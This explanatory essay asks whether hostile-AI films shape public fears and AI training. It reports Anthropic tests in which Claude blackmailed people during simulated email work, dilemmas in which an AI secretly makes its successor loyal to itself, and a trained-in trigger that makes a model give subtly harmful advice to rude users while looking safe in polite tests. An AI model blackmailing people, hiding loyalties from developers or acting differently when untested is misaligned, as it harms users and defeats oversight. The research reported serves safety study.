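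Films about hostile AI could make people fear armed robots that want revenge, distracting them from systems that pursue the wrong goal or gradually take over human work. They could also encourage people to dismiss any warning about AI because it sounds like a film plot.

The British survey offers some support for the first possibility, since so many people thought AI meant robots. But recent polls don't suggest that a robot rebellion is the public's main fear about AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so autonomously. Still, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

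*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which were most likely to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If decades of films had left people with a powerful fear of extinction by AI, campaigners should find that fear easier to use.

Films may still mislead people about where the danger lies. In The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (September 2026), for example, Rich Lowry responds to warnings from Anthropic's researchers by saying that people who have seen how *The Terminator* ends are unlikely to be foolish enough to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons would be sensible, but it would do little about an AI that copied itself onto other computers, or an economy that no longer needed people. A reader who learned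 about the danger from the film could easily overestimate how much safety this precaution would provide.

Lowry's suggestion that a film can prevent the disaster it shows isn't absurd, though. The journalist Fred Kaplan has described how, in June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his top general whether such a break-in could happen, and the general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. This shows that a story can influence policy by reaching the right person, although one president's reaction isn't evidence about audiences in general.

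### Or do they make the danger sound silly?

Lowry's column also illustrates the opposite effect. He compares a rapid improvement in AI to Skynet becoming self-aware at 2:14 in the morning, and says that if America slowed its research while China cheated on a deal, "we'd still get Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics". He ends by saying that we aren't living in the plot of *The Terminator*. Steven Greenhut's column for the R Street Institute used Skynet similarly the same month. Such comparisons invite readers to treat researchers' warnings as science fiction.

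Lowry also argues that a hostile AI would need some physical means of killing everyone, that people could unplug it, and that a treaty with China would be hard to enforce. None of these arguments depends on *The Terminator*, so it is hard to tell whether the film made him sceptical or just gave him a way to express it.

If films have made extinction sound silly, that could also explain why voters give it low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers other explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Voters who can choose only two issues may also put the cost of living first because they have to pay the rent this month.

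A simple, direct test would give two groups the same warning from the same scientist, mention Skynet to only one, and compare how seriously each group took it. Of these studies, Carpenter's survey on killer robots is the closest to that test, and the frightening name made no clear difference there.

### When AI reads the stories

Films and novels could also affect AI itself. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes writing about AI, some of it science fiction in which AI lies, kills or refuses to be switched off. If someone later tells the model that it is an AI about to be shut down, it may respond as the AIs in those stories do.

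Anthropic considered whether stories of hostile AI explained the blackmail in its 2025 tests. Kutasov and colleagues compared three possible causes. Training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, other parts of the training might have had an unintended side effect, or the safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that these gaps were largely responsible. Most of the safety training had used ordinary chat, whereas the test put the model in charge of an email account. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character in that story would probably act.

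Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves but did less to change its expectations of AI in general. The model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the problem.

The team then had a model write new stories in which an AI follows the principles Anthropic has set for Claude, and trained a model on them. The stories came to about 14 million tokens, roughly the length of 100 novels. None was about blackmail or the other tests, but misbehaviour fell significantly. In a larger experiment, the team added about 12,000 stories to a collection of documents on Claude's principles. Many of these stories showed a character dealing calmly with criticism or setting healthy boundaries. Adding them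 cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

These experiments show that good stories can help, but they don't show that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues say the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by removing the science fiction. They are also unsure which feature of the new stories matters, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked.

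### Changing what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), from the British AI-safety group Geodesic Research and several universities, tested the causes more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying mainly the text about AI that each was trained on. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. The third was trained on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI behaving badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI behaving well. The extra documents made up about 1% of the total, or very roughly the length of 40,000 novels.

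The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers based some questions on articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same situations. They based the others on textbooks and wrote no documents about them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer. The last column gives the results after further training as an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

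| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The model trained on less text about AI gave the harmful answer less often, which supports the idea that human writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed news, research and friendly portrayals as well as hostile ones, so we can't tell from this result how much *The Terminator* or any other story contributed. Some of the effect might come from safety researchers' descriptions of how AI could deceive people.

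Documents about well-behaved AI cut harmful answers on the article questions by 36 percentage points, while documents about badly behaved AI raised them by only six and made no difference on the textbook questions. Adding good examples also worked better than removing the other documents about AI. Developers who worry about science fiction therefore don't need to remove it from the training data, and doing so might leave a model poorly prepared for the situations it describes.

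After assistant training, the model trained on the bad examples throughout pretraining chose the harmful answer less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the final rate was 42% or 43%, worse than for ordinary text.

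### Does fiction have a special effect?

The extra documents in the main experiment ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction and film summaries. The team also tested fiction separately by rewriting out-of-copyright novels to include kind AI characters, giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, for example. These stories did much less than the targeted documents to reduce harmful answers. Tice and colleagues point out that much of a novel is scenery and plot, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a raft trip to a dilemma about designing its successor.

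This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with stories, but the experiments differed. Anthropic used larger models, wrote its stories to show an AI character's reasons and state of mind, and tested behaviour in simulated office work instead of with multiple-choice questions. The results are compatible if stories work best when they clearly show how a character decides what to do. Nobody has compared the two kinds of story in the same model, so this explanation is a guess.

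Stories can influence how an AI behaves even when they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person asking another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on subjects such as medicine and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users.

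Models can even pick up attitudes that characters never express in words. In another set of stories, an adviser helps well with spreadsheets but shows through body language that they dislike them. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

The researchers found that an assistant picked up more habits from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones, and more from characters at famous universities than from otherwise identical characters at less famous ones. If ordinary pretraining works the same way, the Terminator may be a fairly harmless influence, because it has little in common with a helpful assistant. HAL 9000 would be more worrying, because it is courteous and good at its job.

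That is an extrapolation, since these models were trained on thousands of similar stories in a concentrated final stage, whereas any one story is a tiny part of pretraining data. *The Terminator* could have a noticeable effect only through the huge amount of writing about it and similar films.

### A narrow change or a general one?

Critics can object that stories might change a model's answers in a few familiar situations without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Some of Tice and colleagues' results support this. Their documents made little difference on general personality tests and failed to prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly more broadly. Choosing the right answer from two options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with access to real tools. The team tested small models, and because it trained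 each version only once, part of the difference between versions could be chance.

Anthropic found the same weakness in a more obvious approach. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasons reduced misconduct to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

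The story experiments are more convincing because the stories were so unlike the tests. A model that behaves better at work after reading about someone setting healthy boundaries has learned something fairly general. In Geodesic's experiment, the good documents also helped with the textbook questions, which the documents didn't cover. Anthropic also found that the benefits of its documents lasted through further training. But all the tests were artificial, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't examine.

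*Story Imprinting* shows why such situations could be hard to find. The model trained on 100 stories about vengeful advisers seemed safe with polite users, but behavior it had learned from the stories appeared in about one in six conversations with rude ones. Testers who never insulted it would have found nothing wrong.
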